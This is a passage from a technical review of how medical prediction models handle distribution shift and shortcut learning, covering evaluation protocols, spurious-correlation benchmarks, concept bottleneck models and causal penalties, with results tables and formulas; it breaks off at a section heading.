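On average, the models scored 0.87 on data from their own source and 0.68 on outside data, while the estimate of the outside score averaged 0.64. In eight of the 11 comparisons, the estimate was closer to the outside score than the ordinary test score was. Its average absolute error was about 0.05. When the team tested the scrambled models on scrambled outside data, the average score was only 0.52, which supports the view that most of what those models had learned was specific to their own source.

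The subtraction is only a rule of thumb, because a scrambled model's score measures how much a network *can* predict from pixel brightness or letter counts, and the normal network may rely on those patterns less, or hardly at all. The estimate was 0.18 too low for electrocardiograms, possibly because thickened heart muscle often produces larger voltages, which are a real sign of disease and remain in the data after scrambling.

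The method also misses any shortcut that depends on shape but leaves the overall mix of pixels unchanged. It has no obvious equivalent for a table of laboratory results, where each column has its own meaning. Many theory-grounded models use such tables, so the method can help assess black-box alternatives but does not compare them with theory-grounded models.

### Leaving out one site at a time

With data from several hospitals, researchers can train a model on all but one, test it on the one left out, and repeat this for each hospital. Consistently good results are stronger evidence than a single external test, because one new hospital may happen to resemble the old ones. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) criticises the standard definition of domain generalisation for considering only a single test domain. Even so, the same shortcut may work at all the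 hospitals in a study, especially if they belong to one network or use the same software.

A model trained on data from several hospitals may still rely on differences between them. Ong Ly and colleagues trained a model on X-rays from Boston and the NIH and tested it on Stanford's. It scored 0.85 on images from its training sources but 0.69 on Stanford's, where a model trained on Boston alone scored 0.73. They suggest that the network may recognise each image's source and use shortcuts specific to it. The combined training set was less than half the size of the Boston set, which may partly explain the lower Stanford score.

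The way researchers choose the final model can also spoil the test. Suppose a team trains 50 versions and reports the one that does best at the left-out hospital. The team has then used that hospital's data to select the model, so the data are no longer unseen. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) argues that any method for generalising to new domains is incomplete without a rule for choosing among versions.

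*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) compared nine algorithms on seven image datasets, using three rules for selecting a model. Ordinary training, when carefully implemented, performed as well as the best specialised methods. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) attributes most of the earlier reported gains to inconsistent evaluation. A comparison between a carefully built mechanistic model and a neural network with default settings has the same problem.

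### Planted shortcuts, worst groups and reversals

In a *planted-shortcut* experiment, researchers create the change in the data themselves, instead of accepting whatever changes come with new data as in the designs so far. They might add a small mark to most of the training images that show disease, then test on images where the mark is absent or unrelated to the disease. Since they know which correlation is spurious, a drop in accuracy is easy to interpret. A pass shows that the model resisted that particular mark, but real shortcuts may be fainter, more numerous or harder to separate from the disease.

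*Worst-group accuracy* is a model's accuracy on the group of test cases where it does worst. Researchers divide the cases by both label and suspected shortcut, using a correlation that was already in the data or that they built into it. Suppose 95% of the waterbirds in photographs appear over water and 95% of the landbirds appear over land. A model that uses only the background is right 95% of the time, but it misclassifies every waterbird over land, so its worst-group accuracy is zero. A high score shows that the model works in each group the researchers defined, but not how well it works in other groups.

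The most severe test reverses a correlation that held in training. In Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with added color, color agrees with the label in 90% of cases in one training domain, 80% in the other and 10% in the test domain, so a rule that uses only color does well in training and fails in the test. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports that standard methods kept high accuracy in the first two domains and did poorly in the last. The gap between their worst and typical results was much smaller when the data included another domain with the correlation reversed.

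A model that passes a reversal test can't be relying heavily on the correlation that the test reverses. This result is more useful when such a reversal is likely in practice, because a model that ignores the correlation may predict worse after milder changes.

### Accuracy on the line

Neural networks that score highest in their training domains usually score highest elsewhere too, whereas the opposite might be expected if they depended mainly on shortcuts. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared many models on shifted versions of standard image collections, satellite pictures and wildlife photographs. Models that were more accurate on data like their training data were also more accurate on the shifted data, across different designs, settings, amounts of data and lengths of training. The relation was weaker for some artificial image corruptions and for a set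 of tissue slides from different hospitals.

The pattern is called *accuracy on the line*, because the models lie close to a straight line on a suitable graph. Formally, for some slope a and small tolerance ε, every model f satisfies

$$\left|\Phi^{-1}\big(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}}(f)\big)-a\,\Phi^{-1}\big(\text{acc}_{\text{OOD}}(f)\big)\right|\le\epsilon$$

Here ID ("in-distribution") means the training domains and OOD ("out-of-distribution") means the new ones. The function Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the cumulative normal curve, stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where gaining one percentage point is harder.

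Accuracy on the line is a problem for the claim that theory protects against shortcuts. If it held everywhere, the best way to choose a model for a new hospital would be to take the one that was most accurate in the old hospital, whether or not it contained any theory. But the line describes how models compare with one another, so all of them can lose a great deal of accuracy in the new domain and still stay in the same order.

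### Benchmarks in which the shortcut still works

Another explanation is that the tests seldom include changes that would expose a shortcut. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* gives the example of a model trained on photographs that show cows mostly on grass and camels mostly on sand, which may label any animal on grass a cow. The shortcut will still work on photographs from another country if they also show cows on grass.

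Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that many popular benchmarks have this fault. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, an earlier paper on the same question, states that a test is suitable only if the non-causal correlation reverses in the new domain or has a sufficiently lower signal-to-noise ratio there.

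A small example shows what "sufficiently" can mean. Let the label y be 1 or −1 with equal probability. One signal equals y plus noise in every domain. Another equals my plus separate noise, where m is 1 in training but can change, and both noises are normal with variance 1. A model adds the stable signal to w times the changeable one and predicts the sign of the total. Its accuracy is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{1+wm}{\sqrt{1+w^2}}\right)$$

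| Weight w on the changeable signal | Training, m = 1 | m = 0.8 | m = 0 | m = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| 0.5 | 91.0% | 89.5% | 81.4% | 67.3% |
| 1 | 92.1% | 89.8% | 76.0% | 50.0% |

At m = 0.8, the models rank in the same order of accuracy as in training, so a benchmark with this shift would show accuracy on the line. The order reverses at m = 0 and m = −1. The model with w = 1 becomes less accurate than the one that ignores the changeable signal only when (1 + m)/√2 is below 1, which means m is below about 0.41. As in the blood-test example from the previous section, a modest weakening of the signal is not enough to reverse the order.

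Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues derive general conditions, which they describe as necessary and sufficient, for a distribution shift to reveal a model's reliance on spurious features. When the conditions hold, there is no "accuracy on the line", the strong correlation across models between accuracy before and after the shift. The researchers found this correlation in most of the leading datasets they audited, which suggests that most are unsuitable for testing this kind of robustness. For better tests, they recommend looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that disrupt established correlations.

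The argument weakens much of the evidence against theory-grounded models. When a black box wins on a benchmark where every shortcut still works, the result doesn't show which model would do better once a shortcut fails. The result still matters to a hospital whose data will change as little as the benchmark's did, since the black box would predict better there. Researchers who dismiss every benchmark on which black boxes win also risk circular reasoning. To avoid it, they have to establish whether a correlation changed without looking at which model did better.

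### Subsets that the average hides

Even when the average follows the line, part of a test set may not. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, introduce a method called OODSelect to find such parts. They first train between 710 and 4,200 neural networks per dataset and record which new cases each network classifies correctly. For a chosen number of cases S, the method then looks for the subset on which accuracy has the lowest correlation with accuracy in the training domains:

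$$\min_{\mathbf{s}\in\{0,1\}^d}\ \text{corr}\big(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}},\,\text{acc}^{\mathbf{s}}_{\text{OOD}}\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\mathbf{s}\|_1=S$$

The vector **s** has a 1 for each of the d selected cases and a 0 for the others. There are too many possible subsets to check them all, so in practice the method gives each case a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights gradually.

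In their chest X-ray experiment, the networks learned from four collections to say whether an X-ray showed any abnormality, and the team tested them on a fifth. Over all 71,433 test images, the correlation between old and new accuracy was 0.86. On a subset of 55,000 images, or 77% of the total, it was −0.60. The networks that looked best in the training domains therefore tended to do worse on most of the test images. These are the largest subsets in which the team found a correlation of about −0.3 or lower:

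| Test set | All cases | Subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Online comments, toxic or not | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Tumor slides, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| Objects in photographs | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Tumor slides, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Wildlife cameras | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| Objects in sketches | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

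To check whether the negative correlation was just a result of searching so many cases, the team chose the subset with some networks and measured the correlation on others. The negative correlation weakened but did not disappear when the two groups of networks had different designs. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation. The correlation was near zero on the cases that most networks got wrong, so the method did more than pick out difficult images.

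It is less certain that spurious correlations caused the reversal, because a systematic difference in labelling could have a similar effect. If radiologists in the new hospital called a certain shadow normal while those in the old ones called it abnormal, a network that had learned the old convention well would make more errors on those images than one that had learned it poorly. The selected X-rays did differ somewhat from the full set, as 68% of them showed a category of pleural conditions (affecting the lining of the lungs), against 61% overall. But the team acknowledges that the available patient information may not capture the features responsible, and that some of them may be invisible to people.

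The study shows that a high average correlation can't establish that shortcuts are harmless. It included no mechanistic models, so it doesn't show that theory would have helped on these images. The team has released the subsets, so other researchers can test different kinds of model on them.

### When benchmarks rank methods differently

Tests designed around spurious correlations can rank the same methods differently. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, examined eight benchmarks and 22 methods of training neural networks. The best method on Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures with misleading backgrounds, was second worst on NICO++, which shows objects in different surroundings.

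One proposal sets three requirements for a valid benchmark. Ordinary training must do clearly worse on some groups than on others, since otherwise there is no failure to correct. The benchmark must also give different methods different worst-group scores. Finally, it should rank methods much as other benchmarks do if spurious correlations make them similarly difficult.

To measure that difficulty, Bell and colleagues train one model in the ordinary way and another with extra weight on cases from small groups. They then compare how well the two explain the group with the worst results:

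$$K=\log\frac{P(Y^{\text{WG}}\mid X^{\text{WG}},M_{\text{reweighted}})}{P(Y^{\text{WG}}\mid X^{\text{WG}},M_{\text{ordinary}})}$$

A high K means that discouraging the shortcut makes the correct labels in this group much more likely under the model. K is 1.32 for Waterbirds and −0.47 for NICO++, which suggests that NICO++ is difficult mostly for reasons other than the shortcut. Averaging a method's scores over the two datasets would therefore combine measurements of different abilities.

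ImageNetBG, a test of how backgrounds affect object recognition, met none of the requirements. Under ordinary training, the standard deviation of accuracy across its groups was only 0.65 percentage points, compared with 12.65 for Waterbirds. MultiNLI, a language test, met the requirements on group differences and on separating methods, but K had no sensible relation to its agreement with other benchmarks. Bell and colleagues point out that MultiNLI was designed for another purpose.

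Only a few of the 22 methods combined high worst-group accuracy with consistent results across benchmarks. These included giving rare cases more weight, sampling them more often, and concentrating training on the group with the highest error. Most of these methods, like the calculation of K, require a group label for each case, so they are of little help with a shortcut that nobody has identified.

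### A minimum protocol for comparing the two kinds of model

A fair comparison gives both models the same patients and the same available inputs. If the modeller discards some inputs because of the theory, the black box should be run once with all the inputs and once with the reduced set. For example, if a network with the reduced set does as well in new hospitals as physiological equations do, the theory's benefit came from the choice of inputs. Adding a small regression that doesn't use the theory helps to separate the effect of the equations from that of simplicity.

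Both models also need the same tuning effort. The team should decide in advance how many versions to try and how to choose among them, and should make that choice using only data from the training hospitals. Years of expert work on the equations are also tuning, so the team should report whether the experts had seen data from the test hospitals.

For every hospital, the results should include each model's performance as well as its shift gap, since a poor model can have a small gap. They should also include *calibration*, which is how well predicted risks match actual frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 20% of the patients it gives a 20% risk of death will die. AUROC doesn't measure calibration, because it depends only on how the model ranks patients by risk. If better treatment halves every patient's risk, a model can keep the same AUROC while predicting twice as many deaths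 as occur. Doctors who treat everyone above a fixed predicted risk would then treat many patients unnecessarily.

Comparing the two models requires several test hospitals, because thousands of patients from one hospital still provide only one example of a change between hospitals. Even five hospitals give limited evidence. If each model were equally likely to win at each hospital, and the results were independent, a given model would still win at four or more of the five about 19% of the time.

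Finally, the team should name in advance a correlation that it expects to change, then measure it in both the training and the test data. In the blood-test example, the team would check how strongly the number of tests predicts severity in each hospital. It could also train a model on the number of tests alone. If that model's performance hardly drops in the new hospital, the correlation still holds there, and the comparison cannot show which model would hold up if the correlation disappeared.

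## Experiments with shortcuts planted in the data

Models built on medical concepts usually rely less on a planted shortcut than black boxes do, but they rarely ignore it completely. The protection depends on what the concept scores actually measure. Adding a black box to recover lost accuracy can make the model rely on the shortcut again.

In these experiments, researchers make one irrelevant factor correlate with the label in the training data, then remove or reverse the correlation in the test data, so the results apply only to that factor. Researchers control the change most tightly when the factor is an artificial mark. When they select patients by age instead, everything correlated with age changes too.

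### Reading accuracy after a reversal

Suppose two labels are equally common and the planted factor matches the label in every training case. A model that uses only this factor will be right 100% of the time on test data where the factor still matches the label, 50% of the time where the two are unrelated, and 0% of the time where the factor always matches the opposite label. A model that ignores the factor will score about the same on all three tests.

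Most models fall between these extremes. In a simplified case, a model follows the shortcut in a fraction q of cases and judges the rest by the disease, with accuracy a. Its overall accuracy is q + (1 − q)a before the reversal and (1 − q)a after it, so the drop equals q. If accuracy falls from 90% to 50%, q is 0.4 and a is 0.5/0.6, or 83%. A model with 50% accuracy after a reversal may therefore have learned a good deal about the disease, even though it does no better than chance in that setting. Real models mix several signals in each case, so q is only a rough guide.

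### From an X-ray to a diagnosis through concepts

A concept bottleneck model predicts the diagnosis only from its scores for named concepts, so an irrelevant factor can influence the diagnosis only by changing those scores. Yang, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *A Textbook Remedy for Domain Shifts*, built one such model for chest X-rays and another for skin lesions. They searched 5.5 million articles from PubMed, a database of medical research, and used GPT-4, a language model, to turn relevant passages into 150 questions for each kind of image, such as whether an X-ray shows ground-glass opacity, a hazy patch in the lung.

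A network converts the X-ray into a list of numbers. For each question, a logistic regression uses those numbers to estimate the probability that the answer is yes. To train the regressions, the team took X-rays with written reports from MIMIC-CXR, a large collection, and used a second language model to label whether the concept was present according to each report. The last step is a weighted sum of the 150 probabilities. If the probability of opacity is 0.8 and its weight for respiratory infection is 3, opacity adds 2.4 to the total for infection.

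The team also had a language model state whether each concept should count for or against each diagnosis. These answers form a table of +1s and −1s, $W_{\text{prior}}$, and a penalty keeps the learned weights W close to it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{prior}}=\frac{1}{N\,N_C}\,\big\|\tanh(W)-W_{\text{prior}}\big\|_1$$

Here N is the number of diagnoses and $N_C$ is the number of concepts. The tanh function maps each weight to a value between −1 and 1, so a weight with the wrong sign receives the largest penalty.

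A shortcut can still enter through the concept predictor. Suppose most patients with opacities in the training reports were too ill to stand, so technicians X-rayed them lying down. The regression for opacity could then learn to recognise body position. The final stage would use its output as medical evidence, and anyone reading the weights would see only the word "opacity".

A shortcut can also enter through *leakage*, in which the concept scores carry information about something other than the concepts. Suppose a model has scores for two similar concepts, opacity and haziness. Let z be how hazy the lung is, and let s be 1 at one hospital and −1 at another. If the opacity score is z + 0.05s and the haziness score is z − 0.05s, both look accurate. But weights of 10 and −10 on the two scores give exactly s, so the final stage can identify the hospital. Rounding each score to yes or no would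 remove most of this information, along with the model's degree of certainty. The penalty above discourages this particular combination of weights, because both concepts should count in the same direction.

Corbetta, Six Dijkstra and colleagues (2025), in *In-hoc Concept Representations to Regularise Deep Learning in Medical Imaging*, warn that a network learning concepts and labels at the same time may satisfy both goals by encoding a shortcut that happens to occur alongside the concept. To prevent this, they tried teaching the concepts and labels in separate stages, but this did significantly worse than teaching both together in a test with artificial shapes.

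### Concepts chosen by language models

*Robust and Interpretable Medical Image Classifiers via Concept Bottleneck Models* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2023) used a simpler design for chest X-rays. GPT-4 listed the visual signs of each disease, and BioViL, a network trained to match medical images with text, scored how closely each X-ray resembled each sign. Only the final weights needed training.

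In the experiment on sex, every training image of atelectasis (partial collapse of a lung) came from a man and every image of effusion (fluid around the lung) came from a woman. The test set had the opposite pairing. In the experiment on age, the normal training images came from patients aged 16 or under and the abnormal ones from patients aged 70 or over, and the test set again had the opposite pairing. A milder version allowed 10% exceptions in training. In the last experiment, which separated COVID-19 from other pneumonia, the pneumonia images came from one medical system in training and another in the test.

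| Accuracy on the test set (%) | Sex | Age, no exceptions | Age, 10% exceptions | COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained from image to label | 21.7 | 3.3 | 13.8 | 51.7 |
| BioViL's image features, no concepts | 71.6 | 9.4 | 13.7 | 51.1 |
| GPT-4's concepts | 79.6 | 50.7 | 53.4 | 62.4 |

The middle row is the fairer comparison because the concept model used the same image network. Compared with that row, the concepts added 8 points when the shortcut was sex and about 40 when it was age, but the concept model was still right only about half the time after either age reversal. On four ordinary X-ray datasets without a planted shortcut, it did about as well as the image features or slightly better.

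Accuracy depended heavily on the list of concepts, but the advantage did not come from expert wording. In the age test with no exceptions, accuracy was 50.7% with GPT-4's own list, 44.8% with descriptions written by radiologists and 38.5% with concepts that GPT-4 extracted from 100 X-ray reports.

### Whether the bottleneck or the medical knowledge helps

Yang and colleagues ran a broader test, with five planted shortcuts for X-rays and five for skin lesions. The shortcuts included age, sex, race, skin color, body position and the hospital or collection that supplied the image. In each of these datasets, positive training cases came from one group and negative cases from another, and the test set reversed the pairing. The team also used ten ordinary datasets with random splits. The figures below are average accuracies in per cent.

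| Model | X-rays: before reversal | X-rays: after | X-rays: ordinary data | Skin: before reversal | Skin: after | Skin: ordinary data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large network, fully retrained | 96.7 | 17.0 | 70.2 | 95.6 | 47.6 | 84.3 |
| Weighted sum of fixed image features | 95.2 | 30.7 | 73.8 | 91.9 | 52.1 | 82.8 |
| Network trained on concept data, no bottleneck | 86.9 | 55.1 | 67.0 | 88.9 | 59.1 | 77.2 |
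| Bottleneck with concepts picked from each dataset | 93.5 | 34.8 | 72.1 | 89.9 | 51.4 | 80.0 |
| Bottleneck with PubMed concepts | 89.7 | 58.8 | 73.1 | 86.0 | 70.5 | 78.1 |
| PubMed concepts plus a black box | 95.2 | 30.6 | 74.7 | 92.2 | 52.0 | 81.7 |

The PubMed model beat the fully retrained network by 41.8 points on reversed X-rays and 22.9 on reversed skin images. Against the stronger model in the second row, the gains were 28.1 and 18.4 points. The gains were uneven, and on X-rays the PubMed model scored worse than guessing after the reversals for age (38.8%) and body position (45.3%). It also scored about six points lower than the retrained network on ordinary skin images.

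The third row helps separate the effect of medical knowledge from that of readability. This network learned from the same concept data but predicted from ordinary image features that nobody can read. It recovered 24.4 of the 28.1 points on X-rays and 7.0 of the 18.4 on skin images. Most of the X-ray gain therefore came from training on medical concepts, while the bottleneck mattered more for skin lesions. On the ordinary X-ray datasets, the unreadable version scored six points lower than the bottleneck version.

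A readable bottleneck did not by itself make a model resist shortcuts. The method in the fourth row chose its concepts using the same biased images it trained on. When the planted shortcut was the hospital that supplied the skin image, this model's accuracy fell from 100% to 8.6%, lower than that of any black box. The PubMed model scored 77.5% in the same test.

Retrieving documents made less difference than the paper's title suggests. For X-rays, the average of the accuracies before and after the reversal was 72.9% when GPT-4 proposed concepts without any documents, 74.3% with PubMed and 72.0% with textbooks. For skin lesions, the three figures were 78.4%, 78.3% and 77.5%.

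It is also uncertain how well the scores measured the concepts. Two medical students rated a sample of the PubMed X-ray concepts 3.70 out of 4 for relevance to diagnosis, but 2.77 for whether someone could verify them from the image. If a sign is hard to see, a concept predictor may be more likely to rely on something else that tends to appear with it. Yang and colleagues trained the concept predictors on separate images without the planted pairing, so their experiment did not test what happens when the same shortcut affects both stages.

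### When the list of concepts is incomplete

A pure bottleneck discards everything that is not on its list, so it may miss useful signs that experts don't know about. One remedy is to add a black box that corrects the bottleneck's errors, but this lowered accuracy after the reversal to almost exactly that of the image features alone (last row of the table).

In *Learning Concept Credible Models for Mitigating Shortcuts* (2022), Wang, Jabbour and colleagues looked for a safer way to include missing concepts. Their causal graph divides the content of an image X into parts that are relevant to the label Y and parts that are not. The relevant parts are known concepts C, such as bone spurs, and unknown concepts U. The shortcut S, such as scanner type, changes only the irrelevant parts, but in the training data it is correlated with the relevant concepts and so with the label.

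The method assumes that changing S leaves C unchanged. For example, a new scanner must not affect whether the model detects a bone spur. It also assumes that once C is known, S gives no further help in predicting Y. Checking either assumption requires knowing what S is.

Their simplest example is Y = C + U, with S equal to C in every training case. Any prediction of the form (1 − t)C + tS + U fits the training data perfectly. Ordinary least squares with the smallest possible weights chooses t = 0.5, which gives half the credit to the shortcut. If C, U and S each have variance 1, and U is independent of the other two, the mean squared errors are:

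| Prediction | Training | Tie broken | Tie reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5C + 0.5S + U | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| C only (pure bottleneck) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C + U | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The pure bottleneck is unaffected by the shortcut, but it does no better than the first model, even after a full reversal, because it omits U. It would do better than the first model after a reversal if U had a smaller effect on the outcome.

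Wang and colleagues propose two ways to reach the third model. The *residual* variant first fits a bottleneck, then trains a network to predict the remaining error. In the example, that error is U, which S doesn't help predict, so the network doesn't use S. The variant can fail if S and U are correlated, because S then helps predict the remaining error.

Their other variant trains on known concepts and image features together, with a penalty that favors the concepts. If θ_c contains the weights on the known concepts and θ_x the weights on everything else, the penalty is

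$$J(\theta_x,\theta_c)=\|\theta_x\|_1+\sqrt{\|\theta_x\|_1^2+\|\theta_c\|_2^2}$$

Weights outside the known concepts appear in both terms, so they are penalized more. In the example, J is 2.41 at t = 0, 3.08 at t = 0.5 and 4 at t = 1. All three predictions fit the training data equally well, so t = 0 is chosen because it has the smallest penalty. U keeps its weight because removing it would increase the error. The team set the penalty strength to the largest value that did not significantly reduce accuracy in the training domain.

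They tested both variants on 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. The known concepts were attributes such as beak color. As the shortcut, they tied the amount of random noise in a picture to the species. The clean test set had no added noise.

| Model | Accuracy with the shortcut | Accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|---|
| Image only | 75.7% | 55.8% |
| Image and concepts, no penalty | 76.0% | 69.7% |
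| Pure bottleneck | 71.6% | 72.8% |
| Bottleneck plus residual | 75.6% | 76.0% |
| Image and concepts with penalty | 76.0% | 75.2% |

The pure bottleneck was 17 points more accurate than the image-only model on clean images, but about four points less accurate when the shortcut still worked. Both new variants avoided the four-point loss. To imitate an incomplete or mistaken list of concepts, the team replaced more and more of the concepts with random numbers. The pure bottleneck lost the most accuracy, while the new variants stayed more accurate than the other models on clean images until no real concepts were left.

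The team also trained the concept predictor on biased pictures, so that it could learn the shortcut too. The new variants kept their advantage under partial bias but lost it when the noise followed the species as closely as possible. In another test, the researchers tied the noise directly to the species label, so that it carried information missing from the concepts. The residual variant did worse than the image-only model on the biased data and on some of the clean data, because the shortcut could explain errors left over from the first stage. The penalty variant was still more accurate than the image-only model on clean pictures.

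In their chest X-ray experiment, the models had to detect oedema, excess fluid in the lungs, and the patient's sex was the shortcut. The "known concepts" were 2,048 internal values from a network trained to detect an enlarged heart. Medical knowledge suggested that this related task would be useful, but people could not interpret the values. All the models did worse as the team weakened and then reversed the link between sex and oedema in the test data. With a training correlation of 0.65, the penalty variant was the most accurate overall. After training with stronger correlations, the pure bottleneck did better when the test data differed greatly from the training data.

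### Steering a network towards a known sign

A network can also receive guidance about concepts without having to make its predictions from them alone. Corbetta and colleagues tried this for diabetic retinopathy, which is damage to the retina caused by diabetes. Their concept was microaneurysms, tiny bulges in blood vessels that are an early sign of the disease. They pasted patches containing microaneurysms onto healthy retinal images and patches of healthy tissue onto others, then used the network's internal responses to the two sets to find a direction associated with microaneurysms.

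During training on the diagnosis, a penalty discourages internal responses that point away from the concept directions. If h is the response to an image and $\hat h$ is the part of it that lies along those directions, the penalty is

$$D=1-\frac{h\cdot\hat h}{\|h\|\,\|\hat h\|}$$

The team planted visual markers that matched the label in every training image. They then tested four common network designs on images with the markers reversed and on images without markers. The table shows balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for healthy and diseased eyes.

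| Network | Reversed, ordinary training | Reversed, with penalty | No markers, ordinary training | No markers, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 14.8% | 31.5% | 75.3% | 80.1% |
| ResNet152 | 14.6% | 16.8% | 84.8% | 82.3% |
| DenseNet121 | 43.7% | 65.7% | 88.9% | 85.3% |
| InceptionV3 | 18.0% | 49.1% | 79.7% | 66.3% |

The penalty raised the score after reversal in every design, but the results varied widely between runs and none of the individual gains was statistically significant. The effect was smallest for ResNet152, the largest network. Three of the four designs also became less accurate on images without markers, so their gap shrank partly because they recognised the disease less well.

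The gains were much smaller when the test images came from other real datasets. Without planted markers in training, the penalty raised average balanced accuracy on five outside collections of retinal images from 57.2% to 58.3%. This gain was statistically significant, but both figures are close to what guessing would achieve. On the original collection, the penalty lowered accuracy from 96.8% to 94.7%.

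Corbetta and colleagues also found that a bottleneck with a black-box correction resisted the markers well unless they matched the label in every training example. This may explain why the same kind of model failed in the experiments by Yang and colleagues, where the pairing had no exceptions. When there are exceptions, a network can learn from the cases in which the shortcut gives the wrong answer. Without the correction, the retinal bottleneck did no better than guessing, which is an extreme example of how an incomplete list of concepts can limit a model.

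### Penalising departures from an estimated causal structure

For tables of patient data, a computer can try to infer which inputs are causes. Bhasker, Kolbinger and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive-CaRe*, use an algorithm that estimates a causal graph while allowing for hidden variables. It sets $A_j$ to 1 if input j looks like a possible cause of the outcome or appears to share a hidden cause with it, and to 0 otherwise. Training then adds a penalty for relying on the remaining inputs:

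$$\Omega=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{d}\left|x_{ij}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{ij}}\right|(1-A_j)$$

Each term multiplies the value of input j for patient i by how quickly the prediction f changes with that input. The sum covers N patients and d inputs.

In the simulated data, two inputs cause the outcome and one is pure noise. A "proxy" input is an effect of the outcome, as a fever is an effect of an infection. A spurious input predicts the outcome as strongly as the proxy does in the training data but becomes random in the test data. The table gives F1 scores, which combine missed cases and false alarms into a number between 0 and 1.

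| Model | Training F1 | Test F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Small neural network | 0.99 | 0.81 |
| Same network with causal penalty | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Logistic regression | 0.99 | 0.76 |
| Logistic regression on selected causal inputs | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| CASTLE, an earlier causal method | 0.64 | 0.56 |

The penalty reduced the network's shift gap from −0.18 to −0.08, but only by making it worse on the training data, as its median test score did not change. An analysis of the inputs showed that the penalised network relied more on the two causes and less on the spurious input. It also relied less on the proxy, even though the proxy's relation to the outcome was the same in the training and test data. According to the equations that generated the data, predicting a positive outcome whenever the proxy is above zero would be right about 98% of the time in both. The penalty applied to everything except likely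 causes, so it suppressed the most accurate stable predictor along with the shortcut.

Bhasker and colleagues also used simulated records from a patient-monitoring system to predict high blood pressure. A network with standard protections against overfitting had a median F1 of 0.70, compared with 0.67 for a network with a weak causal penalty and 0.56 for one with a strong penalty. They then tested the method on 500 real patients from a study of serious illness, where it was about as accurate as the other models. The test patients came from the same data as the training patients, so this experiment does not show whether the penalty helps in a new setting.

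### Removing artefacts from a clinical language model

Language models that read hospital notes can learn from templates, headings and repeated text. Mu and Chen (2026), in *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable*, propose a way to remove such signals, called CAST. They first train a *sparse autoencoder*, which breaks a language model's internal state into thousands of features, with only a few active at once. Another language model then examines the ten passages that activate each feature most strongly and labels the feature. If three separate runs all call it a formatting or anonymisation artefact with no relation to mortality, CAST suppresses it:

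$$\tilde h_t=h_t-\sum_{j\in\text{artefacts}}z_{t,j}\,w_j$$

Here $h_t$ is the internal state at word t, $z_{t,j}$ is how active feature j is at that word, and $w_j$ is the direction in which that feature moves the state. The later layers then learn the task from the corrected state.

Mu and Chen used 49,832 discharge notes from intensive care patients to predict death within 30 days of leaving hospital. They compared CAST with ordinary training in eight settings, using two clinical language models. With CAST, AUROC rose in five settings and fell in three, with changes between −0.003 and +0.026. Calibration error fell in seven of the eight. In the setting with the largest rise in AUROC, from 0.832 to 0.858, deleting visible artefacts from the notes before training gave 0.855.

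A further comparison supports the labels. Blocking artefact features improved performance, while blocking the same number of features related to mortality reduced it. But Mu and Chen did not plant a shortcut or test the model at another hospital, so their results do not show that CAST makes the model resist spurious correlations. They also acknowledge that doctors have not yet checked the labels and that some artefacts may carry useful clinical information.

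### What researchers must know in advance

None of these methods requires researchers to name the shortcut before they begin, but each needs some other knowledge in its place.

| Method | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues' concept scores | A list of concepts and a network that can match them to images |
| Yang and colleagues' bottleneck | A list of concepts and many images with written descriptions |
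| Wang and colleagues' penalty | Concepts that the shortcut does not affect |
| Corbetta and colleagues' penalty | A small set of images with the disease's signs outlined |
| Adaptive-CaRe | A reasonably accurate estimate of the causal graph |
| CAST | A language model that recognises artefacts once it sees them |

Yan and colleagues also compared their model with two rival methods, Fish and LISA, that need a label for the suspected shortcut in each training case. In the age test with no exceptions, Fish scored only 6.0% and LISA 2.3%. The age labels helped little because the training data contained no healthy older patients or ill younger ones.

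Choosing the settings is harder when the shortcut is unknown. Corbetta and colleagues first tuned their penalty on validation images with the same markers as the training images. This favored settings that let the network use the markers, and resistance hardly improved. They got the larger gains only with settings from their experiment on artificial shapes, where they could test the network without its shortcut.

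## Comparing causal features with all features on 16 prediction tasks

Nastl and Hardt compared models restricted to causal features with models that use every available input on 16 tasks without a planted shortcut. The causal models did not predict better in new domains on any of the tasks. This is strong evidence against discarding every input that isn't a cause, but weaker evidence about causal knowledge in general, because several of the causal feature sets left out nearly everything that could have predicted the outcome.

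### The tasks and their domains

Nastl and Hardt took 14 tasks from TableShift, a benchmark for distribution shift in tabular data, and two from earlier work. The outcomes include diabetes, death in hospital, unemployment and whether a person voted. In each task, the models learned from some groups of people and made predictions for a different group.

Only some of these domains are places. For income, the models learned from every US census division except New England, which was the new domain. For diabetes, the domains are racial groups. For high blood pressure, the new domain is people who are overweight or obese, and for sepsis the domains differ in how long patients stayed in intensive care. For death in hospital, the new domain is patients with Medicare, the public insurance that mainly covers people over 65. All the patients in that task came from one medical centre in Boston, so it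 doesn't test how a model transfers between hospitals.

### Sorting the inputs

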